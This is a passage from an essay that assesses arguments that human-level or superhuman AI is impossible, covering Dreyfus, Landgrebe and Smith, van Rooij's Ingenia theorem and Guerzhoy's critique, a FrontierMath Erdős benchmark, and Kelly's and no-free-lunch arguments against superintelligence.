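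His verdict on the non-formal area was right about programs with hand-written rules. Researchers spent decades writing rules for translation, vision and common sense, but the resulting programs rarely worked outside a narrow setting. Machines became good at translating and at recognising objects in photographs once engineers trained them on examples instead.

Whether this confirms or refutes Dreyfus depends on which of his claims is meant. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described two schools of AI, one that relied on logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, and one that relied on statistics and took learning as its model. Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, observe that the logic school met his criticism with hostility, while neural network researchers were more sympathetic. This is understandable because nobody ever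 wrote down the rules for getting a joke, and if an LLM can explain one, it uses billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules.

Dreyfus wrote that progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", but LLMs run on digital chips. His underlying mistake was to assume that a machine built out of exact operations could deal only with exact information. A neural network does exact arithmetic, yet it can handle vague sentences.

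Dreyfus's claim about bodies is harder to judge. An LLM has no body and can still translate in context and solve riddles. A defender of Dreyfus could say that it gets its know-how from the writings of people who had bodies. That may well be true, but it would mean that a machine can pick up a good deal of human know-how without a body of its own.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith have a more general argument, which would apply just as much to machines that learn. Their book and their October 2026 essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make it roughly like this:

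1. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. To match human intelligence, a computer would need an adequate model of the system that produces it.
3. That system, a human organism in its natural and social surroundings, is a complex system.
4. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system.
5. So no computer will ever match human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. The weather is a standard example of a complex system, while a clock isn't complex in this sense even if it has ten thousand parts. Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that they attribute to complex systems. The elements and boundaries of such a system change over time, different kinds of element interact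 in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, and its behaviour depends on its context. It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, a term from statistics that most of the formal argument relies on.

The premise that nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system has some support. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny roundworm, but the reviewer for Astral Codex Ten notes that they still can't model its behaviour. That only shows that they have failed so far, though. Jonathan Simon agrees that good approximations often take a lot of resources, but doubts that they are unavailable in principle. He notes that exact solutions are already hard to find for three bodies that attract one another, yet NASA's recent missions (one hit an asteroid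 with a spacecraft in 2022) suggest that people find a good enough approximation when they really want one.

### Ergodicity and a losing bet

A process is ergodic if its average over one long history matches its average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it 6,000 times will get about the same average as 6,000 people who roll it once each. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages need not match, and what happens in one history can depend on where it started and what has happened since.

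Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, which looks like a gain of 5 per cent a round. But over a long run a player gets about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.95, per round, so the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

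Suppose many players start with £100 each. After two rounds the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,150, but the typical player has 52p, because a few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money.

### From the bet to machine learning

An LLM learns by reducing its average error on a set of training examples. If f is the model, xᵢ is one of n inputs, yᵢ is the right answer to it and ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is, training makes this number small:

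R̂ = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Users care about a different number, the expected error on the cases that the model will meet later:

R = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Learning theory treats a model's average error on its training examples (R̂) as an estimate of its expected error on new cases (R), which works if both sets of cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say this condition is never met for human intelligence, because it and its surroundings are non-ergodic. New kinds of behaviour keep appearing, and no sample from the past can represent them. If they are right, good performance in training, however good, doesn't guarantee that a model will do well in future.

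The bet is a poor illustration of this. It is non-ergodic, but the coin never changes. A program given the results of a thousand rounds would learn both factors and the odds, and could then correctly predict what will happen to the average and to the typical player. So a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith partly concede this when they warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that real systems keep changing in ways that nobody can sample, which the mathematics of ergodicity does little to support.

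A model without a guarantee may still work. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no mathematical guarantee of driving safely in Hanoi, but most people would adapt. Developers have to test a given model to find out how well it adapts. They can also keep training it as the world changes, though they will always be a bit behind.

### Brains as proof that intelligence is possible

Brains are physical objects that produce intelligence, so the laws of physics must allow it. This is the obvious reply to any argument that intelligence is impossible, and Landgrebe and Smith accept it, since they are strict materialists. But the reply shows only that some arrangement of matter can be intelligent, and a digital computer is a different arrangement.

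The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is supposed to close this gap. The original Church-Turing thesis was about mathematics, and held that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) can compute anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about nature, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer, which could. If Deutsch is right and the brain is a finite physical system, such a computer could in principle simulate a brain and everything it does.

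Landgrebe and Smith's first of three answers is that the principle is an unproven conjecture. This is correct, and anyone who cites it as settled physics is overstating the case. But to show that intelligence is beyond computers, they would need to find something in the brain that violates the principle, as Penrose tried to do, and they don't claim to have found anything.

Their next answer is that a simulation needs a starting point. Someone would have to supply the brain's Hamiltonian (the expression that determines how a quantum system changes over time), the exact state of about 10²⁶ particles, and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all that. This is their best answer, and Dreyfus said much the same in 1965, but it makes their claim of impossibility much weaker. They don't regard complex systems as uncomputable once someone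 knows the equations, and they say the models are unobtainable "in practice", yet the same essay claims that no machine will ever achieve AGI. At most, they have shown that nobody will build an intelligent machine by copying a brain particle by particle, which AI companies aren't trying to do.

Finally, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. But that is true of every person. A simulated brain that lived one unpredictable life and could not predict the stock market would still have exactly the intelligence that they say no computer can have.

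Some supporters of AI appeal instead to the universal approximation theorems, which show that even a simple kind of neural network can match any continuous function as closely as one likes over a bounded range of inputs, if the network is large enough. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, then some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems guarantee only that suitable network settings exist, not that training on a finite amount of data would find them. They add that the theorems assume a fixed function and a bounded range of inputs, whereas the real world keeps changing. They are right about this, and the theorems are weak evidence that anyone will build AGI, though the theorems are not evidence against it either.

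### Copying a brain or building something that works

The main problem with Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the second premise, that a computer needs an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence. Jonathan Simon distinguishes copying one particular brain from building another system of the same type. Forecasters may be unable to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a simulated hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Someone who wants to live for ever as a computer program might need a perfect copy of their own brain, but AGI requires only a system with human-level intelligence. That system doesn't have to be as complex as a human being, just as Deep Blue didn't need a model of Kasparov's brain to beat him at chess.

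An intelligent program doesn't have to be a model of a person. The word "model" makes this easy to miss, because every program is a piece of mathematics, so in a sense a computer only runs models. Landgrebe and Smith come close to assuming from the start that an intelligent program must model a person. Szczęch (2024), in *Jobst Landgrebe, Barry Smith, Why Machines Will Never Rule The World*, reports that their foreword defines AI as the use of mathematics to model the functions of the human brain. Their argument wouldn't apply to a machine that did the same work in some other way.

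Defenders of the argument could reply that a machine must at least model the world around it, which is complex too. Simon, like Rapaport, doubts that people model the world exactly. He points out that the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If rough approximations are good enough for people, they should be good enough for machines. And if people can't cope with the world's complexity by using approximations, then human-level intelligence doesn't require coping with it.

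Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence, although nobody can model those processes mathematically. But if the brain copes without an adequate mathematical model, coping doesn't require one, and they need another reason why a machine could not do the same. They could reply that a computer has only its models while a brain has something else, but they don't identify what that is, and they have already agreed that computers can simulate complex systems whose equations are known.

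It is also hard to believe that brains cope without preparation, since they evolved over hundreds of millions of years and each person then has a long childhood. Brains evolved without a mathematical model of anything, and engineers can train a neural network without understanding how the finished network works. Landgrebe and Smith answer that training only yields huge implicit models, which can't capture a complex system any better than explicit ones. This may be true, but it assumes what they are trying to prove.

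Simon considers a fallback position, that a machine must itself be a complex system to be intelligent. He doubts this, and thinks digital systems may be complex systems anyway. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules for switching squares on a grid on and off produce elaborate patterns that nobody designed. A neural network in training is non-ergodic, because it can get stuck in one of many states.

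The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith adds a discussion of the difference between knowing how and knowing that, which brings them close to Dreyfus. In the October essay they say that nobody could ever collect training data for practical know-how, because it operates below the level of consciousness. This seems too strong. A robot records data about its grip every time it tries to pick up a cup, and this doesn't require anyone to be conscious of anything.

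### A test on unsolved problems

The first edition came out in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. According to Astral Codex Ten, Landgrebe and Smith argued there that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and concluded that machines would never have it. Chatbots now hold long conversations about almost anything. The October essay describes LLMs as partial models of language that get the syntax mostly right, which seems to understate what they do.

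Landgrebe and Smith devote much of the essay to benchmarks. They argue that high scores often come from contamination, where a benchmark's questions or answers have got into a model's training data, and they cite OpenAI's own audit of a well-known programming benchmark. They are careful to say that flawed benchmarks weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but do not show that it is impossible, a distinction other sceptics should also make.

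To their credit, they also make a prediction. They say the models will fail if testers keep using new material that developers can neither train on nor tune for, because the models cannot cope with sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long message to a chatbot is a sequence nobody has written before. They presumably mean problems that are new in some deeper way.

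Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good way to test this, because a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. But testers have to check that a problem really is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, objected that GPT-5 had only found solutions that were already published.

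Bloom later helped to design a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 unsolved problems as the most interesting and apparently the most difficult, and only included a problem if a human's solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. It has to write a complete proof or disproof in the computer-checked language Lean.

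A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, which don't count towards its score. It solved one of the first two in all six attempts, using what seem to be three distinct arguments, so that success is unlikely to have been luck.

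One of the extra three is from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The powers of two have this property (1, 2, 4 and 8, for example), but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that no such set could improve on the powers of two by more than some fixed factor. Astra disproved this by showing that a large enough set can beat them by any factor.

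None of these proofs can have been in Astra's training data, so the prediction fails as Landgrebe and Smith stated it. Their essay is dated 9 October, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) had already reported the results on 1 September. More solutions followed, and by 29 October the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October collection of manuscripts.

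Astra failed far more often than it succeeded. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the problems that it never solved, and all its attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch AI describes mathematical breakthroughs by AI as real but fairly uncommon. But human mathematicians had failed on all 68 problems, so Astra's failures don't show a weakness that people lack. The rules may also make a model look worse than it is, because it can find a correct argument and then use up its budget translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

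It is less clear how new the ideas in these proofs are. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a solution to an open problem may just recombine known techniques, and that experts need time to tell whether it does. The caution is reasonable, but they add that solutions to open problems often do this, and nobody concludes that the mathematicians who find them can't cope with novelty.

Landgrebe and Smith's prediction covered anything absent from the training data, and they derived it from how models learn, which is the same in mathematics as elsewhere. Their best defence is that mathematics is a special case, because a conjecture in Lean is completely precise and its rules never change, while their argument is about open-ended situations such as a conversation or a failing business. Astra's proofs provide little evidence about such situations. But to exempt mathematics, Landgrebe and Smith need to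 name a kind of new situation that people handle and that machines never will.

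## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of human intelligence. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, are willing to assume that human thought is a form of computation, so that a program that behaves like a person must exist in principle. But they claim to have proved that nobody could find such a program by training a machine on examples of human behaviour, because the search is intractable. Nearly all current AI is trained on examples, so the result would be very important if it were right.

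### The engineer's task

The proof, called the Ingenia theorem, begins with a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can keep collecting examples of what people do in different situations, all free of error and bias, and may use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Real engineers have to use whatever data they can scrape from the internet. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore reason that if the task is too hard for Ingenia, it must be too hard for everyone else.

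Each example consists of a situation, s, and something a person did in it, b, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The formal version of the task is called AI-by-Learning. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, for an algorithm A that picks human-like behaviours slightly more often than blind guessing would. With probability at least δ(n), the algorithm must satisfy this condition:

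Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn at random from Dₙ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | the maximum length of a situation's description, in bits |
| D, Dₙ | the distribution that the examples come from, and its version for situations of size n |
| A(s) | what the algorithm does in situation s |
| B | the set of all possible behaviours |
| Bₛ | the behaviours that people might display in situation s |
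| Pr | the probability, over random situations, that A(s) belongs to Bₛ |
| ε(n) | the margin by which A has to beat chance |
| δ(n) | the minimum probability that training produces such an A |

The vertical bars count the members of a set, so |Bₛ|/|B| is how often a machine would succeed by picking behaviours at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might display ten of them, random picking succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and A has to succeed slightly more often than that. The margin ε(n) and the probability δ(n) can both shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d. With d = 2 and situations of 1,000 bits, a margin of one in a million is enough.

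This is a very low standard, because the machine can behave unlike a human nearly all the time and the training only has to work occasionally.

### From learning to coin tosses

To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. The solver can draw examples that each consist of a string of n bits and a label, 0 or 1. The solver also gets a number k and a guarantee that one of these two statements is true:

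1. Some efficient program of length at most k predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of length at most k predicts the labels with a success rate above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to δ(n) above).

The solver has to say which. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The extra term in the second statement is tiny: if n is 10,000 and δ is 1/2, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10³⁰. So the labels either follow a rule perfectly or are effectively coin tosses.

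Telling these apart can be hard because a rule can be so well hidden that its labels look random to anyone who hasn't found it. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would also yield efficient methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

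The next part of the proof shows that anyone who could do Ingenia's task efficiently could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has an efficient learning method.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give its examples to the method as if they were human behaviour. The bit strings are the situations, the labels 0 and 1 are the only two behaviours, and K equals k.
3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the one that scores best.
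4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that the labels follow a rule. Otherwise answer that they don't.

If there is a perfect rule, the method should sometimes produce a program that scores at least 1/2 + ε(n), and with enough runs it almost certainly will. If there is no rule, no program of the permitted length can score that well. So the procedure efficiently gives the right answer nearly every time. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient solution, so Ingenia's learning method can't exist.

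### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that claims that AGI is inevitable in the foreseeable future are "false and misleading". They say that anything engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind or even a coherent part of one, such as language or reasoning. They argue that building the parts separately wouldn't help, because nobody could then put them together efficiently. In their view, existing systems are decoys that look human in casual use but must go wrong in exponentially many situations. They write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough.

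A 2026 news item from Radboud University, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, puts this even more strongly. It quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", and that companies won't get close even with astronomical resources. The theorem doesn't directly support either "never" or "the next few decades", because it is about how fast the work grows as situations get longer and doesn't give a number of years for situations of any particular length.

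The conclusion about decoys is doubtful even if one accepts the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail to meet the theorem's low standard of doing barely better than chance. But chance here means picking at random from everything a machine could do. There are nearly 12 million strings of five letters, and almost none is a sensible answer to "What is the capital of France?", yet any chatbot will say Paris. A defender could correctly reply that the standard covers every kind of human situation, including ones far longer than anybody has tested, but then the theorem is poor evidence about how chatbots will do in the situations people put them in.

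Van Rooij and colleagues also treat "human-like" and "human-level" together, although only the first appears in their formula. A machine succeeds at AI-by-Learning when it does something that a person might do. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which had learned go entirely by playing against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. If it won with moves that no person would have made, those moves would be failures under the formula.

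### Any distribution or the human one

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more basic fault in the argument, which uses D to mean two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. But in the proof, the learning method's examples come from Perfect-vs-Chance and can follow any distribution that a program can sample efficiently. A method that works on human behaviour might be useless on those examples.

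The proof is valid if Ingenia needs a method that works "regardless of the distribution", the wording in the paper's appendix. Guerzhoy accepts that no efficient method can do that. But learning to predict people is only one case of that much more general task, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some rules are easy to run but too hard to learn from examples.

A problem that is intractable in general can still have easy instances. For example, the shortest round trip through a set of cities is easy to find if they all lie around the shore of a circular lake, because the best route follows the shore.

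Guerzhoy draws a comparison with satisfiability, or SAT, which is like setting a row of switches to meet a list of conditions. SAT is intractable in general, but easy if each condition involves only two switches. Suppose one condition is "A is on or B is off". Turning A off forces B off, which may force another switch, and following the chain shows whether it ends in a contradiction. If a condition involves three switches, ruling out one option leaves a choice between the other two, and the choices multiply. It would be a mistake to call a two-switch puzzle hopeless because SAT is intractable, and Guerzhoy thinks van Rooij and colleagues have made the same mistake about human behaviour.

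He also argues that the proof would rule out learning tasks that machines can do. It uses no facts about people, so one could replace situations and behaviours with photographs and their labels, and prove by the same steps that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A neural network learned to do this in 2012, so either the definitions or the proof must be wrong, unless the engineers managed an intractable task. Guerzhoy admits that this is a remote possibility for ImageNet, so he adds the simpler example of learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The proof would imply that this is intractable too, although it is obviously easy.

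### A brightness threshold and a cipher key

Suppose every picture has an average brightness from 0 to 255, and counts as bright if this is at least some threshold t. There are 256 candidates for t. If a picture with a brightness of 100 is dark and one with a brightness of 140 is bright, t must be between 101 and 140, so two examples leave only 40 candidates. A learner whose threshold is off by one will still label nearly every picture correctly.

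Now suppose the situations are blocks of text, and the label is the first bit of the block after someone encrypts it with a secret 128-bit key. This rule has a short program too, since a standard cipher takes a few hundred lines of code and the key adds only 128 bits. But there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and nobody knows a much faster method for a good cipher. A key with even one wrong bit is useless, because the labels it gives are right only about half the time.

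More data wouldn't help. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so 200 examples would almost certainly leave only the right one, but the learner would still have no practical way to find it.

Both rules have short programs, and a computer can quickly produce examples of either, but one is trivial to learn and the other is hopeless. The Ingenia theorem is about learning all such rules with a single method, which is impossible if some are like the cipher. To apply the theorem to people, one would have to show that human behaviour is like the cipher too.

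That seems unlikely because the standard is so low. Human behaviour is full of patterns that show up in small samples. People who say "good morning" usually hear it back, and chess players nearly always make legal moves. A learner that picks up a few of these patterns already does better than chance. With the cipher, by contrast, even 127 correct bits out of 128 are no better than tossing a coin. The theorem was supposed to rule out even a slight improvement on chance, though these examples don't show that a machine could learn everything people do.

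### Inductive bias

Any learner needs an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the examples equally well. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no such preference is best for every problem. The learner in the brightness example was limited to thresholds. If it had allowed every possible way of labelling the 256 levels, it would have had 2²⁵⁶ candidate rules, and the examples of 100 as dark and 140 as bright would have given no grounds for labelling 150 as bright rather than dark.

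The network that did well on ImageNet was convolutional, which means it looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. Once it has learned to recognise an ear in one corner, it can recognise one in another. This helps with photographs because objects can appear anywhere in them, but it would not help with the cipher.

Guerzhoy acknowledges that a better inductive bias doesn't get around the theorem as a claim about all distributions, because Ingenia was already free to choose any learner. But a bias that suits human behaviour could make that behaviour learnable, even though it would fail on other things. He adds that nobody knows whether a good enough bias exists that people could find, and that we may never find out.

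Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, described the theorem in a report on a talk by van Rooij as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is more careful than the paper's abstract, which says that creating human-like systems is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Engineers make assumptions about the class of models whenever they choose a network's design.

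### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy does not claim that a machine can learn AGI from data, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. He thinks someone could try to repair the proof, but would first have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, since one can't prove a theorem about a distribution described only in words. They might then try to show that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, so that any method that could learn it could learn practically anything. Guerzhoy says such a proof would be highly interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues' paper doesn't contain one.

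Another way to defend the proof would be to find some part of human behaviour that no machine can learn. Van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything that is computable. Such a person could encrypt messages by hand, and a machine that saw only the messages and their encrypted versions could not learn to predict the encryption. But no other person could predict it either, so it would be odd to count this as a failing of machine learning in particular. If the examples included the person's written steps, the task might become easy. Guerzhoy also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly use well-known ones, and code for those could be in the training data.

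AI-by-Learning only requires a machine to beat chance on average, which makes this second repair harder. A machine that failed completely on ciphers could still meet that standard by doing well at everything else. The new proof would therefore have to be about the unlearnable part alone, and someone would have to explain why that part matters.

Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures were intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened here, or the widely held assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution is false. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the assumption. This seems hasty, because producing language users may have been an easy case of a problem that is hard in general, as his earlier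 paper would suggest. Evolution also didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, so the argument is a good reply to the abstract's broad claim about creating human-like systems, but not to the theorem, which is about learning from examples.

Without the proof, van Rooij and colleagues still have a respectable conjecture that human-level ability is too hard to learn from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments about LLMs come down to something similar. On his reading, LeCun doubts that a network could learn a model of the world from text, not that a network could contain one. But the performance of new models is evidence for or against such a conjecture, and sceptics can't dismiss that evidence by saying that the conjecture has already been proved.

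### The restatement for psychologists

Van Rooij and colleagues have a partial answer to the charge that D is arbitrary. Their proof admits only distributions that a program can sample efficiently, and according to Guerzhoy, their paper and a social media post by van Rooij both imply that this restriction matters. Human behaviour would meet it if thinking is an efficient computation. Guerzhoy replies that the restriction excludes far too little, since it allows gibberish that no person would ever produce. It also allows the cipher.

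In 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated the result for psychologists in the preprint *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, partly to warn them against replacing human participants in experiments with AI systems. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They neither respond to nor cite Guerzhoy's critique, which had been public since 2024.

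They make some concessions. In the preprint they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human thought and behaviour reliably, but they changed "possibly" to "realistically" in the published version. They also allow, in a footnote to the preprint, that AI systems may predict or mimic what people do on well-defined tasks.

Van Rooij and Guest's warning to psychologists is sound even without the theorem. They point out that people could predict the tides from tables long before anyone could explain them. Similarly, even a machine that perfectly predicted what people will say in an experiment might work quite differently from a human mind.

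## Arguments that superintelligence is impossible

Some sceptics accept that machines may match people, or leave the question open, but deny that any machine could far surpass them. Their arguments often conflate two ideas that the statistician I. J. Good linked in 1965. In a passage reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

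Superintelligence is a level of ability, while an intelligence explosion is a fast way of reaching it. Machines could reach superintelligence through a century of ordinary research, without an explosion. An explosion could also stop before producing superintelligence. Evidence that an explosion won't happen therefore doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible, though people often use it that way.

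### Many scales instead of one

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be turned up like volume. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and he expects AI to produce many alien kinds of mind, none of them simply above ours.

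He may well be right that no single number captures intelligence, but two minds can often be compared without such a number. If a machine does better than the best person at each of a hundred kinds of mental work, it ranks first however the results are weighted. A superintelligence would have to do this in nearly every cognitive domain, so checking for one requires a list of domains rather than a single scale. Someone could still dispute the ranking by pointing to the few domains where the machine doesn't do better, but only by giving those domains most of the weight.

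Kelly also claims that no one machine will do everything better than people do. He appeals to the engineer's rule that you cannot optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose device will lose to specialised ones. But a superintelligence has to beat people, not specialised machines. A decathlete would lose to a specialist in any of the ten events and still beat almost everybody else in all of them. Kelly's other evidence is that two centuries of industry have not produced one machine that outdoes an average person at every physical task. That is a fair observation about machines built for particular tasks, such as cranes and sewing machines, but a computer can take on a different task by loading another program.

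Kelly then asks why human intelligence couldn't already be the maximum, since no other physical quantity seems to be infinite. But a finite limit can still be far above the human level. The speed of light is finite, and aeroplanes still fly much faster than people run. Kelly's own examples also weaken his argument, because squirrels and calculators already surpass us on some of his dimensions of intelligence.

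*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), called Kelly's case unconvincing. It judged the singularity "not imminent" but thought it almost certain that machine intelligence would eventually surpass ours. Kelly ended his essay by writing that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI was remote but greater than zero, so he did not claim that it was impossible. He doesn't seem to have retracted the essay.

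### No free lunch

Kelly said that people don't have general-purpose minds. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) make a more technical version of this claim in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution made people good at what their survival required, and that our intelligence feels general to us only because we can't perceive our blind spots. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

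They also argue that a truly general AI is not feasible, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no method works best for every problem. They cite a version that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, which is about search. An algorithm tries inputs one at a time, looking for one with a good value. Let X be a finite set of inputs, Y a finite set of values, and f a function that gives each input a value. Take any two algorithms, a₁ and a₂, that never try the same input twice. Then for any number of tries m and any sequence of values d:

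Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), where both sums run over every function f from X to Y

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a finds exactly the values d, in that order, in its first m tries on f. So if success depends only on the values found, the two algorithms have the same average success over all possible functions.

Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of four inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions, and an algorithm has two tries to find an input with the value 1. One algorithm tries input 1 and then input 2, while another tries input 4 and then input 3. Each fails only when both of its inputs have the value 0, which happens in 4 of the 16 functions, so each succeeds on 12. Choosing the second input more cleverly doesn't help, because a first result of 0 gives no information about the other three inputs.

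Now suppose that the values never fall from input 1 to input 4. Only five functions fit this pattern: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. The two algorithms no longer tie on these functions, because the one that starts from input 1 finds a 1 in two of them and the one that starts from input 4 finds a 1 in four.

The theorem gives every function equal weight. With many inputs, almost none of the functions has a pattern, so nobody can learn them from a sample or has any reason to. A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* made this point against a similar argument, saying that intelligence would be useless in a completely random universe, but that a machine only has to outperform people in this one.

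The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out machines that are cleverer than people, because it applies to people too. Averaged over all functions, a person searches no better than an algorithm that picks inputs at random, yet people are still cleverer than worms.

Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is that an AI that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so it will lose to one that concentrates on a few. This would be decisive if nothing learned for one task ever helped with another. But they admit that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, though it can also do harm when they conflict. They also allow that a broad system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. That is a big concession, because such a system could still beat people at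 everything.

The paper argues that the field should give up AGI as its goal and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. Citing the paper as evidence that machines will never greatly exceed us therefore reverses its position.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already disputed LeCun's view in a December 2025 post, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that human brains are extremely general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right, but the same is true of every machine, and that fraction includes nearly everything people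 want done.

Hassabis's standard isn't much use for comparing people with machines either. A person with pen and paper can in principle run any program, so by that standard no computer could ever do more than a person can. Superintelligence depends on what a machine can do in a reasonable time.

### Bottlenecks outside the brain

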